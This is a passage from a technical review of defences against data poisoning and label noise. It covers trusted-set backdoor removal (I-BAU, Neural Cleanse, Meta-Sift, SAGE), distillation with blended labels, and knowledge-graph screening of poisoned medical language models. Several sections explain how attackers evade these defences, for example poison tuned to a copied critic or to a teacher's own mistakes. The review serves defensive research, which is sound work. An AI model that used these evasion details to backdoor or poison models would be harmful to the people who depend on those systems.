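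| MNTD | Tell backdoored models from clean ones | 1,000 | AUC | 99.9% | 10 (1%) | 62.8% | 50% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 1,000 | Attack success | 12.6% | 8 (0.8%) | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 1,000 | Attack success | 18.8% | 30 (3%) | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 100 | Test accuracy | 91.2% | 20 (20%) | 81.8% | 70.0% |

AUC is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Zeng and colleagues say these results show that less than 1% poison is enough to cause a dramatic decline, but their figures support this only for I-BAU. Two other defences failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net still helped when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong.

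The two methods for removing backdoors show why sensitivity varies. Both add a reconstructed trigger to some trusted images, keep the correct labels and retrain the model to stop linking the trigger to the attacker's class. A poisoned image in the trusted set reinforces that link. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisoned images can outweigh the correctly labelled ones.

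Other defences decline more gradually. Chen and colleagues report that the performance of De-Pois fell by about 10% on average once the trusted set contained any poison, and fell rapidly only when more than 20% of the set was poisoned. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests three versions of a detector. Their AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 with a clean trusted set, and between 0.88 and 0.93 when 5% of the set carried the attack's trigger. Adding 1% of images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

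A defender who has not tested a method in this way should assume that it needs a completely clean set.

### What inspectors miss

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people can select a set that pure. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of the images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies and had three people inspect each dataset. The annotators saw every image with its label and marked it as clean or poisoned.

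The annotators missed about 8% of the poisons when the attack had changed only the labels, 11% when it had changed both image and label, and over 86% when it had changed only the image. The last figure comes from five attacks, and therefore from 15 of the 48 annotators. The annotators also rejected about 9% of the clean images, so they flagged invisibly altered images hardly more often than untouched ones. CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and people might do better on larger ones.

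These rates make it possible to estimate how likely a trusted set is to be clean. Let c be the contamination fraction, m the share of poisons that an inspector misses and f the share of clean images that the inspector wrongly rejects. Among the images that pass, the poisoned share is

q = cm / (cm + (1 − c)(1 − f)),

and a set of n passed images contains no poison with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses f = 9% and assumes that mistakes are independent.

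| Contamination | Poisons missed | Poison among passed images | Chance that 20 images are all clean | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.11% | 98% | 89% | 33% |
| 1% | 86% | 0.95% | 83% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 78% | 30% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 86% | 9.5% | 14% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 9.9% | 12% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 86% | 49% | 0.0002% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

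A single inspection is enough only when contamination is light and the set is small. For visible faults such as wrong labels, adding inspectors solves the problem with fairly little extra work. If half the data is bad, the chance that a set of 100 images is clean rises from 0.003% with one inspector to 88% when three must all pass each image. Building that set takes about 510 judgements on 265 images, because each inspector sees only what the previous one has passed. The true chance would be lower than 88%, since some images are likely to fool all three inspectors.

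Extra inspectors barely help when perturbations are faint. At 50% contamination, a second inspector would reduce the poisoned share of the passed images only from 49% to 47%. If the inputs may have been altered, the trusted set should come from a source the attacker could not access, even if the images pass inspection.

### Finding a clean subset automatically

A program might be able to pick out clean examples that people cannot recognise, and a few hundred may be enough. Zeng and colleagues first used five existing outlier scores to select the 1,000 least suspicious images from contaminated datasets. None of the scores produced a clean set against every attack, and several sometimes did worse than random selection. One score measured the distance to a class centre reconstructed from a model trained on the contaminated data. In a class where 10% of the images were poisoned, all 100 images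 selected with this score were poisoned.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean examples does badly on poisoned ones. It therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. If B is the part used for training, the aim is to

maximise the sum of L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B,

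where L is the loss and θ(B) is the model that fits B best. B must contain equal numbers from each class and at least half of the dataset. Trying every split is impossible, so the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
2. Make a second pass in small batches. A separate network with about 100 nodes turns each example's current loss into a weight. For each batch, the algorithm makes a trial update of the classifier, uses the result to adjust the weighting network towards a better split, and then updates the classifier with the new weights.
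3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds, to get five classifiers with their weighting networks.
4. Show each pair a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped or blurred version of every image. Average the five weights for each image and keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10 against 12 attacks, and the 1,000 images it selected contained no poison under any of them. The contamination ranged from 1% to 40% of the attacked class. In four of the attacks the poison was spread over all the classes, so up to 40% of the whole dataset was poisoned. Zeng and colleagues also gave I-BAU 1,000 images that Meta-Sift had selected from a contaminated set of traffic-sign photographs. After I-BAU, attack success was 11% with these images, 13% with a trusted set known to be clean, and 97% with a random sample of the contaminated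 data.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift failed at 50% contamination. Selection still removed some of the poison, but by the paper's figures roughly 12% to 32% of the images chosen from the attacked classes were poisoned. This is another case of the one-half barrier. Loss is high whether a model is trained on the clean part and tested on the poison or the reverse, so the method can tell the two parts apart only by assuming that the clean part is larger.

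Meta-Sift's ranking is also reliable only at the top, so it can find some clean data but is poor at finding poisoned data. When Han and colleagues deleted the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from CIFAR-10 sets with 500 poisons, they removed at most 105 of the poisons on average.

Other automatic methods make similar assumptions. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) uses a very strict test to pick a few seed examples in each class and then expands the set from them, but it requires poisons to be a minority of each class. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) assumes poisons are a very small part of the dataset.

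An outside model can get around this limit when the labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues use CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to measure how well each label fits its image. They exclude the 20% of images with the worst fit. To catch poisons with correct labels, they also exclude the 20% that the suspect model learned most easily. They use the remaining images, about 70% of the data, as the trusted set for four existing repair methods. Three of the methods did better with this set than with 5% of genuinely clean data.

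Most of these tests used 5% poison. If most of the data were bad, keeping 70% of it would leave in many poisoned images. But CLIP's score for one image doesn't depend on how many others are bad, so a defender could keep only the few per cent that score best. That should work for random label errors, though nobody has tested it here. It also requires CLIP to recognise the subject. On photographs of house numbers, where CLIP was right only 13% of the time, one attack still succeeded every time after the full defence.

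### Small sets that include known poisons

Inspectors who check examples carefully will find some poisons as well as clean examples, and most defences throw the poisons away. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses both. Its default trusted set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

Training a classifier on 22 images would be hopeless, so SAGE learns to compare images on a different dataset and fits nothing to the verified ones. It has three stages:

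1. **Train a feature extractor.** This network turns an image into a list of 256 numbers. Han and colleagues train it on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes. Each training step uses four groups of 200 images, with two images per class in each group. One group serves as a reference, and the extractor has to predict the labels of the other images from their similarity to it. This teaches it to place images of the same class close together.
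2. **Compare.** The extractor, now fixed, processes the verified images and every other image in the contaminated set. The similarity sᵢⱼ between image i and verified image j is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers.
3. **Vote.** Each verified image votes 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and more similar images have more weight. The score of image i is

   score(i) = Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ),

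   where gⱼ is the vote and τ is a number learned in the first stage that controls how strongly similarity counts. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09, and stay. An image is removed only if its weight on each poison is about ten times its weight on a typical clean image.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three triggerless attacks, which alter training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. They ran each attack at three perturbation strengths, with 500 poisons among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, while discarding 1.5% to 2% of the training data. Between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Test accuracy fell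 by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisons, which reduced attack success from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced success from around 90% to between 13% and 46%, which is still high enough for an attacker to use.

The spread of the clean examples across the classes mattered more than their number. With two clean images from every class, SAGE could find most of the other poisons from two confirmed ones, and it wrongly removed about 200 clean images. When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons and wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

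This probably happens because random selection can miss whole classes. Twenty random draws from ten equal classes miss at least one class 79% of the time, and clean images from a missing class have no close match to vote for them. Chen and colleagues saw a similar decline in De-Pois when the trusted set covered only some of the ten classes. A defender should therefore fill a quota for each class, including rare ones, before adding more examples to any class.

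SAGE also assumes that its few clean examples are clean, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens if some are poisoned. It is much easier to keep poison out of a set of 20 than a set of 1,000. Finding the two poisoned examples may be harder. At 1% contamination, a random search takes about 200 inspections to find two if the inspectors catch every poisoned example, and about 1,400 if they miss 86% of them.

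### When half the data or more is bad

The SAGE tests all used contamination of about 1% or less, so SAGE's performance on a mostly poisoned set is unknown. The vote does not require a clean majority, because it uses only the verified images and an extractor trained elsewhere. There is some evidence that a trusted set can help at higher contamination levels. Yang and colleagues' method found over 99.9% of the poisons in a CIFAR-10 class that was half poisoned, but it identifies the attacked class by comparing it with the others, so it needs most classes to be clean.

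Heavy poisoning would make poisons easy to find and clean examples scarce. If 80% of the data is bad, 100 perfect inspections yield about 20 clean images and 80 poisons. If all 100 went into the SAGE vote, an image equally similar to each of them would score 0.8 and be removed by default. The defender would have to choose the threshold or the proportions of clean and poisoned examples deliberately, and test that choice on verified examples left out of the vote.

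The same error rate would also do more harm when more of the data is poisoned. Missing 4% of 500 poisons leaves 20 in the training set, while missing 4% of 25,000 leaves 1,000, twice as many as the attacks on CIFAR-10 needed. A second round of filtering might help, but the poisons that the first round misses are those that look most like clean data.

A large amount of poison is more likely to come from several sources or to take several forms, and two confirmed examples can't represent them all. Han and colleagues note that even a single attacker could deliberately make the poisons diverse, though this would make them somewhat less effective. In *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) showed a related weakness in De-Pois by building a copy of its critic and using it to design poison that passed the real one. A defender can make such attacks harder by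 keeping the trusted examples secret and choosing them after the data has arrived, when the attacker can no longer adapt to them.

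## Training on labels blended with a trusted model's predictions

A trusted set is usually too small to train a good model on its own, but a model trained on it can still predict a label for every example in the untrusted set. In 2017, Li and colleagues developed a method that trains a new model on a blend of these predictions and the untrusted labels. Later researchers have kept the blend and mostly changed how much weight the predictions and labels each get.

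The method has two stages. First, the defender trains a teacher on the trusted set alone. Then the defender trains a student on all the data, trusted and untrusted, with a blended target for each example:

λy + (1 − λ)s

Here y is the given label, s is the teacher's soft label, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the given labels.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and two photos have the tag "basketball". The first is a selfie, and the teacher gives it a basketball score of 0.1, so its target is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. The second shows a game, and the teacher gives it 0.9, so its target is 0.94. The student learns from both photos, but the selfie counts much less as an example of basketball, whereas a filter would have to either keep the selfie or discard it.

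Engineers normally use distillation to compress a large, accurate teacher into a smaller student. Here the teacher is often weaker than the student because it learns from less data. It can still help if its mistakes differ from those in the labels.

### The best blend

Let y* be the true label. Li and colleagues measure the error of the given labels by their risk R_y, the average squared distance between y and y*. The teacher's risk R_s is the average squared distance between s and y*. A third quantity, the cross term C, is the average product of the two errors, (y − y*) · (s − y*). It is positive when the labels and the teacher tend to be wrong in the same way. The risk of the blended target is then

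λ²R_y + (1 − λ)²R_s + 2λ(1 − λ)C.

Li and colleagues assume that the errors are independent and that C is zero. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight and the lowest risk:

λ = R_s / (R_s + R_y), with risk R_y R_s / (R_y + R_s).

This risk is always below both R_y and R_s. If the labels have a risk of 0.6 and the teacher 0.4, the best λ is 0.4 and the blended risk is 0.24. Even a teacher that is worse than the labels helps: if its risk is 0.9, the blended risk is 0.36, still below the labels' 0.6.

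Without the assumption that C is zero, the same calculation gives

λ = (R_s − C) / (R_y + R_s − 2C), with risk (R_y R_s − C²) / (R_y + R_s − 2C).

In the example, a cross term of 0.2 raises the best achievable risk from 0.24 to 0.33. A cross term of 0.4 raises it to 0.40, the teacher's own risk. The best λ is then zero, and the given labels don't help.

When each image has one true class, these risks can be converted to error rates. A wrong label differs from the truth by 1 in two places, the class it marks and the class it should have marked, so its squared distance from the truth is 2. A label risk of 0.6 therefore means that 30% of the labels are wrong. If the teacher always puts its full weight on one class, a risk of 0.4 means that it is wrong on 20% of the images. The cross term is 0 if the teacher and the labels are never wrong on the same image. It is 0.4 if the teacher gives the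 same wrong class as the label every time it is wrong, and 0.2 if it does so for half of its mistakes and the rest fall on correctly labelled images.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proof that the cross term is zero requires independent errors and a teacher with almost no bias, meaning that its predictions would be right on average if the defender trained it repeatedly on different trusted sets. Li and colleagues consider the low-bias assumption reasonable because they use a high-capacity network.

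A teacher trained on little data is likely to be biased, even if the network is large. Suppose one basketball photo in 500 shows a wheelchair game. Most trusted sets with 100 basketball photos would contain no such picture. Most teachers trained on those sets would therefore make the same mistake on such photos, and averaging their predictions would not remove it.

The next table shows the effect in an example with ten equally common classes. The teacher always puts its full weight on one class and is wrong on 20% of the images, which gives it a risk of 0.40. Its errors are independent of the label errors, and both are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

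| Wrong labels | Label risk | Cross term | Best λ | Blended risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Blending is most useful when a substantial share of the labels are correct. When 80% are wrong, the best target is almost the same as the teacher's prediction, so the student is unlikely to learn much that the teacher hasn't.

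The last row also shows that squared label error is a poor guide to the student's accuracy. With ten classes, labels that are 90% wrong in this way are no better than random, yet blending in a small amount of them reduces the risk from 0.40 to 0.38, only because this makes an overconfident teacher less certain. In the earlier example with a risk of 0.24, the teacher has 60% of the weight, so the blended target always gives its highest score to the teacher's choice of class. The top class is therefore still wrong for 20% of the images, as it was before blending.

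The student can still do better than its targets if their errors are scattered, because it learns from many similar images and the errors partly cancel. If the same number of errors all fall on one kind of image, the student will probably learn them. Both cases can have the same risk. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose squared distance because it made the analysis tractable, and that it does not translate directly into the classifier's accuracy.

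A poisoner who can predict the teacher's mistakes can also make the cross term as large as the teacher's risk. In the example, the teacher is wrong on 20% of the images. The poisoner would give those images the same wrong labels as the teacher, and could mislabel any other 10% of the images. The share of wrong labels would still be 30%, but blending would no longer help. The poisoner doesn't need access to the trusted set if a model trained on similar public data makes similar mistakes.

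### Setting the weight

According to the proposition, a better teacher should reduce λ, the weight on the given labels. The rule that Li and colleagues print for their experiments appears to do the opposite:

λ = mAP(clean) / (mAP(noisy) + mAP(clean)).

Here mAP stands for mean average precision, an accuracy score. The clean score is the teacher's, and the noisy score is that of a network trained on the full noisy dataset. In the formula as printed, a better teacher increases λ, which gives more weight to the noisy labels. The formula may have the two scores swapped, but the paper does not show which version the experiments used.

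The printed and reversed rules give similar values of λ when the test scores are close. For the sports photographs, the scores are 44.0 and 50.7, so the printed rule gives λ = 0.46 and the reversed one gives 0.54. For one of the species datasets, the scores are 22.0 and 38.5, so the printed rule gives 0.36 and the reversed one gives 0.64. Neither rule follows exactly from the proposition, which requires the error of the labels themselves, not the score of a network trained on them.

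A better approach is to estimate the risks and the cross term directly. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, derive the same formula for the related problem of mixing a teacher's predictions with a student's. They prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to find the best weight, because the data would look the same whether the truth matched the teacher's predictions or the student's. A small labelled set is enough to estimate the weight, because the formula needs only three averages.

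For blended labels, a defender could do the same with trusted examples that have both an original label and a checked one. The defender would keep some of these out of the teacher's training, since a teacher looks too accurate on examples it has seen. For each held-out example, the defender would compute both squared errors and the product of the two errors, then average each quantity across the examples and put the averages into the formula. If the held-out examples are a random sample of the untrusted set, the estimate will include any overlap a poisoner has created. Trusted images from an outside source have no original labels, so the defender can't use them for this.

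Even a well-chosen λ has the drawback of treating all examples alike. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, work out the best way to combine a model's prediction with a given label when there are two classes and each label has the same chance p, below one half, of being flipped. The resulting target depends on how certain the model is. For equally common classes, the rule amounts to adding up the evidence as log-odds:

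log-odds of class A = log-odds from the model ± log((1 − p) / p),

with a plus sign if the given label is A and a minus sign if it is B.

When p = 0.3 and the given label is B, a model whose evidence alone makes A 99% likely still gives A a combined probability of 98%. If the model is undecided, the combined probability of A drops to 30%. A fixed λ of 0.4 also gives 30% for the undecided model but only 59% for the confident one, so an unreliable label has far too much influence when the model is confident. But the formula assumes random flips, and a confident model can also be wrong.

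Other researchers have used the trusted set to replace the single weight. *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019) uses it to estimate a separate weight and a new label for each example. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) instead uses trusted examples to correct the training loss for label errors.

### Results on real photographs

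Li and colleagues tested their method on four datasets containing a total of about 480,000 images in 780 categories. They took the noisy images from a public collection of Flickr photographs, and a program labelled each one by matching its title and tags to a Wikipedia entry. The wrong labels were therefore real mistakes, such as "tulip" for a fabric pattern or "abseiling" for a group of spectators.

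Crowd workers checked some of the labels in the Sports and Species-Y datasets. The clean images for Species-I and Artifacts came from ImageNet. The test sets also included background images that belonged to none of the categories.

The table gives mean average precision in per cent. Average precision for a category is high if the model scores the test images that belong to it above those that don't. Mean average precision averages this over all categories.

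| Training method | Sports | Species-Y | Species-I | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only (the teacher) | 44.0 | 18.1 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Noisy data | 50.7 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 22.0 |
| Clean data first, then noisy data | 50.8 | 22.2 | 37.5 | 19.7 |
| Label smoothing | 51.9 | 25.1 | 41.4 | 22.9 |
| Importance re-weighting | 50.8 | 23.7 | 41.6 | 24.8 |
| Average of clean and noisy models | 52.2 | 25.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
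| Distillation | 53.5 | 26.1 | 41.6 | 26.0 |
| All labels cleaned | 54.1 | 27.4 | not tested | not tested |

The student beat its teacher by a wide margin on every dataset, and it also beat the network trained on the noisy data. Distillation closed 2.8 points of the 3.4-point gap between noisy and fully cleaned labels on Sports, and 2.4 of 3.7 points on Species-Y. The teacher was much weaker than the noisy model throughout, so it must have helped because its mistakes were different from the noisy model's.

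The gains over simpler methods were smaller. Label smoothing moves every label slightly towards equal scores for all classes and needs no trusted set. On Species-I it came within 0.2 points of distillation, and importance re-weighting, which gives less weight to labels that look unreliable, did equally well. On Artifacts, averaging the predictions of the clean and noisy models worked better than distillation, but it requires running two networks instead of one. The paper gives one score per method and does not report how much scores vary between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

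The clean set was also large. The ratio of clean to noisy images was 1:1 for Sports and Species-Y and 1:4 for the other two datasets. If these ratios hold for the training images, each teacher learned from roughly 19,000 to 43,000 clean images, or about 70 to 180 per category. Most of the defences in the previous section use between 22 and 10,000 clean images.

At a 1:1 ratio, at least half of the examples had reliable labels. Many of the noisy labels must have been right too, since a network trained on the noisy data came within 4 points of one trained on fully cleaned labels. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cases where most labels are wrong and only a few hundred examples are trusted. A teacher trained on so few examples would be weaker and more biased, and the student would have to rely on it more.

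### Teachers trained on the same bad labels

Li and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, which blends each label with the network's own earlier prediction and needs no trusted set. It gained at most 1.4 points over ordinary training on noisy data. They attribute the small gain to a large cross term, because a model trained on the noisy labels has much the same errors as the labels.

Later work shows such a teacher can still be useful if the label errors are random. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student have the same design and usually learn from the same data. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) analyses a simplified case in which only the last layer of the network learns. Each round of self-distillation in effect averages the labels of images with similar features. If 40% of the labels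 are wrong at random, the average still favours the right label in most groups of similar images, because it is the most common label there.

The averaging also spreads across classes, so too many rounds reduce accuracy. Jeong and Chung find that, at high error rates, a single round works better if the student's target gives a weight of one half to each of the teacher's two highest-scoring classes. This requires the true class to be one of the two.

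*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) proves that, in linear regression, giving the teacher more weight reduces the error caused by random label noise but increases bias. When the labels are very noisy, the best value of λ, the weight on the given labels, can be negative. The student then learns to move away from those labels, which the paper calls "anti-learning".

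A negative weight makes sense when the labels and the teacher err in the same direction and the labels err more. Suppose a label is too high by 2 and the teacher's prediction is too high by 1. Subtracting the label from twice the teacher's prediction then gives the correct value, which corresponds to λ = −1. In the formula above, λ is negative when the cross term exceeds the teacher's risk.

Das and Sanghavi also tested this on image classification, training only the final layer of networks pretrained on ImageNet. On Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, they gave half of the training images random wrong labels. With one network, a student trained only on the teacher's predictions (λ = 0) beat the teacher by 8.5 percentage points, and a student with λ = −0.5 beat it by 10.0. With deliberately confusing wrong labels on Food-101, a set of food photographs, lowering λ from 0 to −0.5 made no real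 difference for the same network.

With λ = 0, the student copied a teacher of the same design, and its advantage over that teacher grew with the share of wrong labels. On Caltech-256, the advantage was about zero with no added errors, 2.5 points with 10% random errors and 6.1 points with 30%.

Some of the gain may come from correcting a badly tuned teacher. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It proves that the best blend improves on the teacher at every penalty strength where a small change in the penalty would change the teacher's error. The guarantee does not apply at the teacher's best penalty. Das and Sanghavi likewise give cases in which self-distillation cannot beat a well-chosen penalty.

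The combination rule of Javanmard and colleagues improved accuracy in two tests with 45% of the labels flipped at random. In detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, ten rounds of retraining with the rule raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 71.4%, while retraining only on examples where the model and the given label agreed raised it to 70.0%. In telling photographs of pho from ramen, the rule raised accuracy from 58.1% to 76.6%, and the agreement-only method raised it to 64.9%. The agreement-only method was ahead after the first round in both tests. The researchers' theory also predicts that retraining can harm a model that is already good.

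These two-class results all cover cases where fewer than half of the labels are wrong. In Das and Sanghavi's two-class theory, the student is always right over a range of error rates where the teacher repeats every wrong label. In one example, they prove this for error rates between 42.3% and 47.5%. Closer to 50%, the student repeats the wrong labels too.

Dang and colleagues extend the two-class theory to cases where more than 50% of the labels are wrong. Their first student then gets every answer wrong, as does a second student trained on the first one's predictions. But the second student is slightly less certain, so extending the change from the first to the second far enough reverses every prediction, which makes them all correct.

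The result does not remove the one-half barrier, because the same data could come from a set with fewer than half of its labels wrong and the two class names swapped. In that case, reversing a perfect model's predictions would make them all wrong. A few trusted examples would show which case applies. With many classes and several kinds of error, no single reversal works, so a teacher trained on trusted data is more useful.

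### Poisoned inputs with a clean teacher

A backdoored teacher can pass its backdoor on to a student. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also backdoor a student distilled from a clean teacher by adding images to the student's training data.

The first test used ordinary poison, meaning images with a trigger and a false label. A clean teacher does not react to the trigger and usually predicts the true class, which counteracts the false label. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time when the student learned only from the given labels, and almost never when it learned only from the teacher. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Distillation from a clean teacher can therefore be a good defence against this kind of poison, provided the given labels have little weight.

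Blending failed against triggered images that the clean teacher itself misclassified as the attacker's chosen class. The false label and the teacher's prediction then agree, so changing the blending weight λ cannot correct the training target. The attack success rate stayed above 70% on CIFAR-100 and above roughly 80% on CIFAR-10 at every weight, including when the student trained only on the teacher's predictions. On CIFAR-10, poisoning a tenth of one class, or 1% of the training set, was enough for a success rate of about 75%. The student's accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

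The tests covered only image classification and one pair of classes in each setting. The attacker also had to check the poisoned images against the teacher's predictions, so keeping the teacher private should make the attack harder, though Ma and colleagues did not measure by how much. They suggest, but did not test, rejecting images when a small alteration changes the teacher's prediction, and looking for groups of similar images that the teacher keeps assigning to an unrelated class.

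A defender who suspects altered inputs could instead distil on images from a source the attacker could not reach. These images would not need labels, since the teacher can supply them. But the student would learn nothing from the untrusted set, and the defender would need many other suitable images.

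## Using a knowledge graph as side information

A teacher trained on a small trusted set often makes biased and overconfident predictions. A knowledge graph can add information that the trusted set lacks. If the poisoner could not change the graph, its contents stay the same no matter how much of the training set is poisoned. Researchers have used graphs to adjust a teacher's predictions, check written statements and supply logical rules.

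### Smoothing predictions over related labels

The distillation paper by Li and colleagues includes a version in which each label's score partly depends on the scores of related labels. If s is the list of the teacher's scores for an image, the new soft label is

ŝ = Gs,

where G is a table with one row and one column for each label. The student then trains on the same blended target as before, with ŝ in place of s.

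Li and colleagues built G from relations stored in Wikipedia. Each stored relation, with the two entities it joins, is called a triple. For species they used the ranks of biological classification, such as family and order. For sports they used category, equipment and genre, and for artifacts they used relations such as type and manufacturer. They filled in the table as follows:

1. Give each label a weight of 1 on itself.
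2. Give its siblings a total weight of 0.4, split equally among them. Siblings are presumably labels with the same parent in the graph.
3. Set all other entries to zero and divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to one.

Suppose bison and yak are each other's only siblings. Their rows contain 1 and 0.4, which become 0.71 and 0.29 after the division. If the teacher gives a photo 0.5 for bison and 0.3 for yak, the new scores are

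bison: 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.3 = 0.44

yak: 0.71 × 0.3 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.36.

Bison still leads, but by 0.09 instead of 0.20. Smoothing helps if the teacher is overconfident and hurts if the teacher can reliably tell the two animals apart. For a teacher that always puts its full weight on either bison or yak, smoothing cuts the squared error of a wrong answer from 2 to 1.02 and raises that of a right answer from 0 to 0.16. It reduces the average error only if the teacher confuses the two animals more than one time in seven.

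Smoothing also makes a wrong label harder to correct when it is a sibling of the true one. If the photo shows a bison but its given label is "yak", and the given labels have a weight of 0.4, the blended target without the graph is 0.30 for bison and 0.58 for yak. With the graph it is 0.27 and 0.61. This helps an attacker who swaps labels between siblings, and it also makes errors harder to correct when annotators mix up similar species.

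### How much the graph contributed

The next table compares distillation with and without the graph. The scores are mean average precision in per cent.

| Dataset | Categories | Stored relations | Distillation | With the graph | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 238 | 273 | 53.5 | 53.7 | +0.2 |
| Species-Y | 219 | 2,833 | 26.1 | 25.2 | −0.9 |
| Species-I | 219 | 2,833 | 41.6 | 42.3 | +0.7 |
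| Artifacts | 323 | 557 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 |

The average change is zero. Plain distillation had already gained 2.4 to 4.0 points over training on the noisy data, so nearly all of the improvement came from the trusted images.

The graph changed the scores most on the two species datasets, where it has by far the most relations per category. It helped on one and hurt on the other, even though both have the same 219 categories. The datasets differ in the source of their clean images. The Species-I teacher learned from ImageNet pictures and may be more overconfident on Flickr photographs, which would make smoothing more useful. The opposite effects could also be due to chance.

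It is also unclear whether the relations themselves matter. Smoothing over any labels would make the teacher less certain, and Li and colleagues did not run a test with randomly chosen siblings, which would separate this effect from that of the relations. They also do not explain how they combined the different relations. If two animals count as siblings because they belong to the same kingdom, each label has very many siblings with tiny weights, and the method becomes almost the same as ordinary label smoothing.

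Even a perfect table of relations would hold no information about any particular image, such as whether it contains a bison. When most labels are wrong, that information still has to come from the teacher.

### Checking statements against stored relations

When the training data is text, a graph can provide evidence about individual examples, because a sentence may state a fact that the graph either contains or lacks. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using language models trained partly on false medical articles. They had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 such articles for less than $100, and these made up at most 1% of the training text. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that a share of 0.001% was enough to increase harmful completions by 4.8%.

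Alber and colleagues first tried three common remedies on poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, put a relevant research abstract in the prompt, or trained the model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. The models had never learned to follow instructions, which may explain why changing the prompt did so little.

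Their own method leaves the model unchanged and screens what it writes:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims in a passage as triples, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
2. An embedding model, which represents phrases with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, finds the closest concepts and relation in a medical knowledge graph. It can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program ignores the inexact ones.
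3. The program accepts the claim if the graph contains the matched triple, and otherwise rejects it.
4. If the claim contains a negation, the program reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no triple in which aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke.

A program built the graph, called BIOS, by extracting concepts and relations from the medical papers and abstracts in PubMed. After removing synonyms, Alber and colleagues had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples.

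They tested the screen on medical passages written by language models. It flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages (recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7%. (Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3%, which does not fit the other figures.) Recall for single claims was lower, at 81.3%, as expected if one rejected claim is enough to flag a passage.

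These results are weaker than they look. The precision and recall, together with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, so flagging every passage would have given an F1 score of about 83%. The same figures imply that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless passages.

Gaps in the graph probably caused many of these false alarms. When Alber and colleagues tested the program on true claims taken directly from the graph and false claims made by shuffling others, it judged 99.4% correctly. The matching step therefore works well when the graph covers the subject and no claims have to be extracted from prose.

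They also tried the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies with few relations other than synonyms. It contained only about 11% of the true relations they tested. Recall rose to 94.5%, but only because the program flagged almost every passage, including, by the same calculation, about 92% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score of 81.8% was lower than flagging every passage would have achieved.

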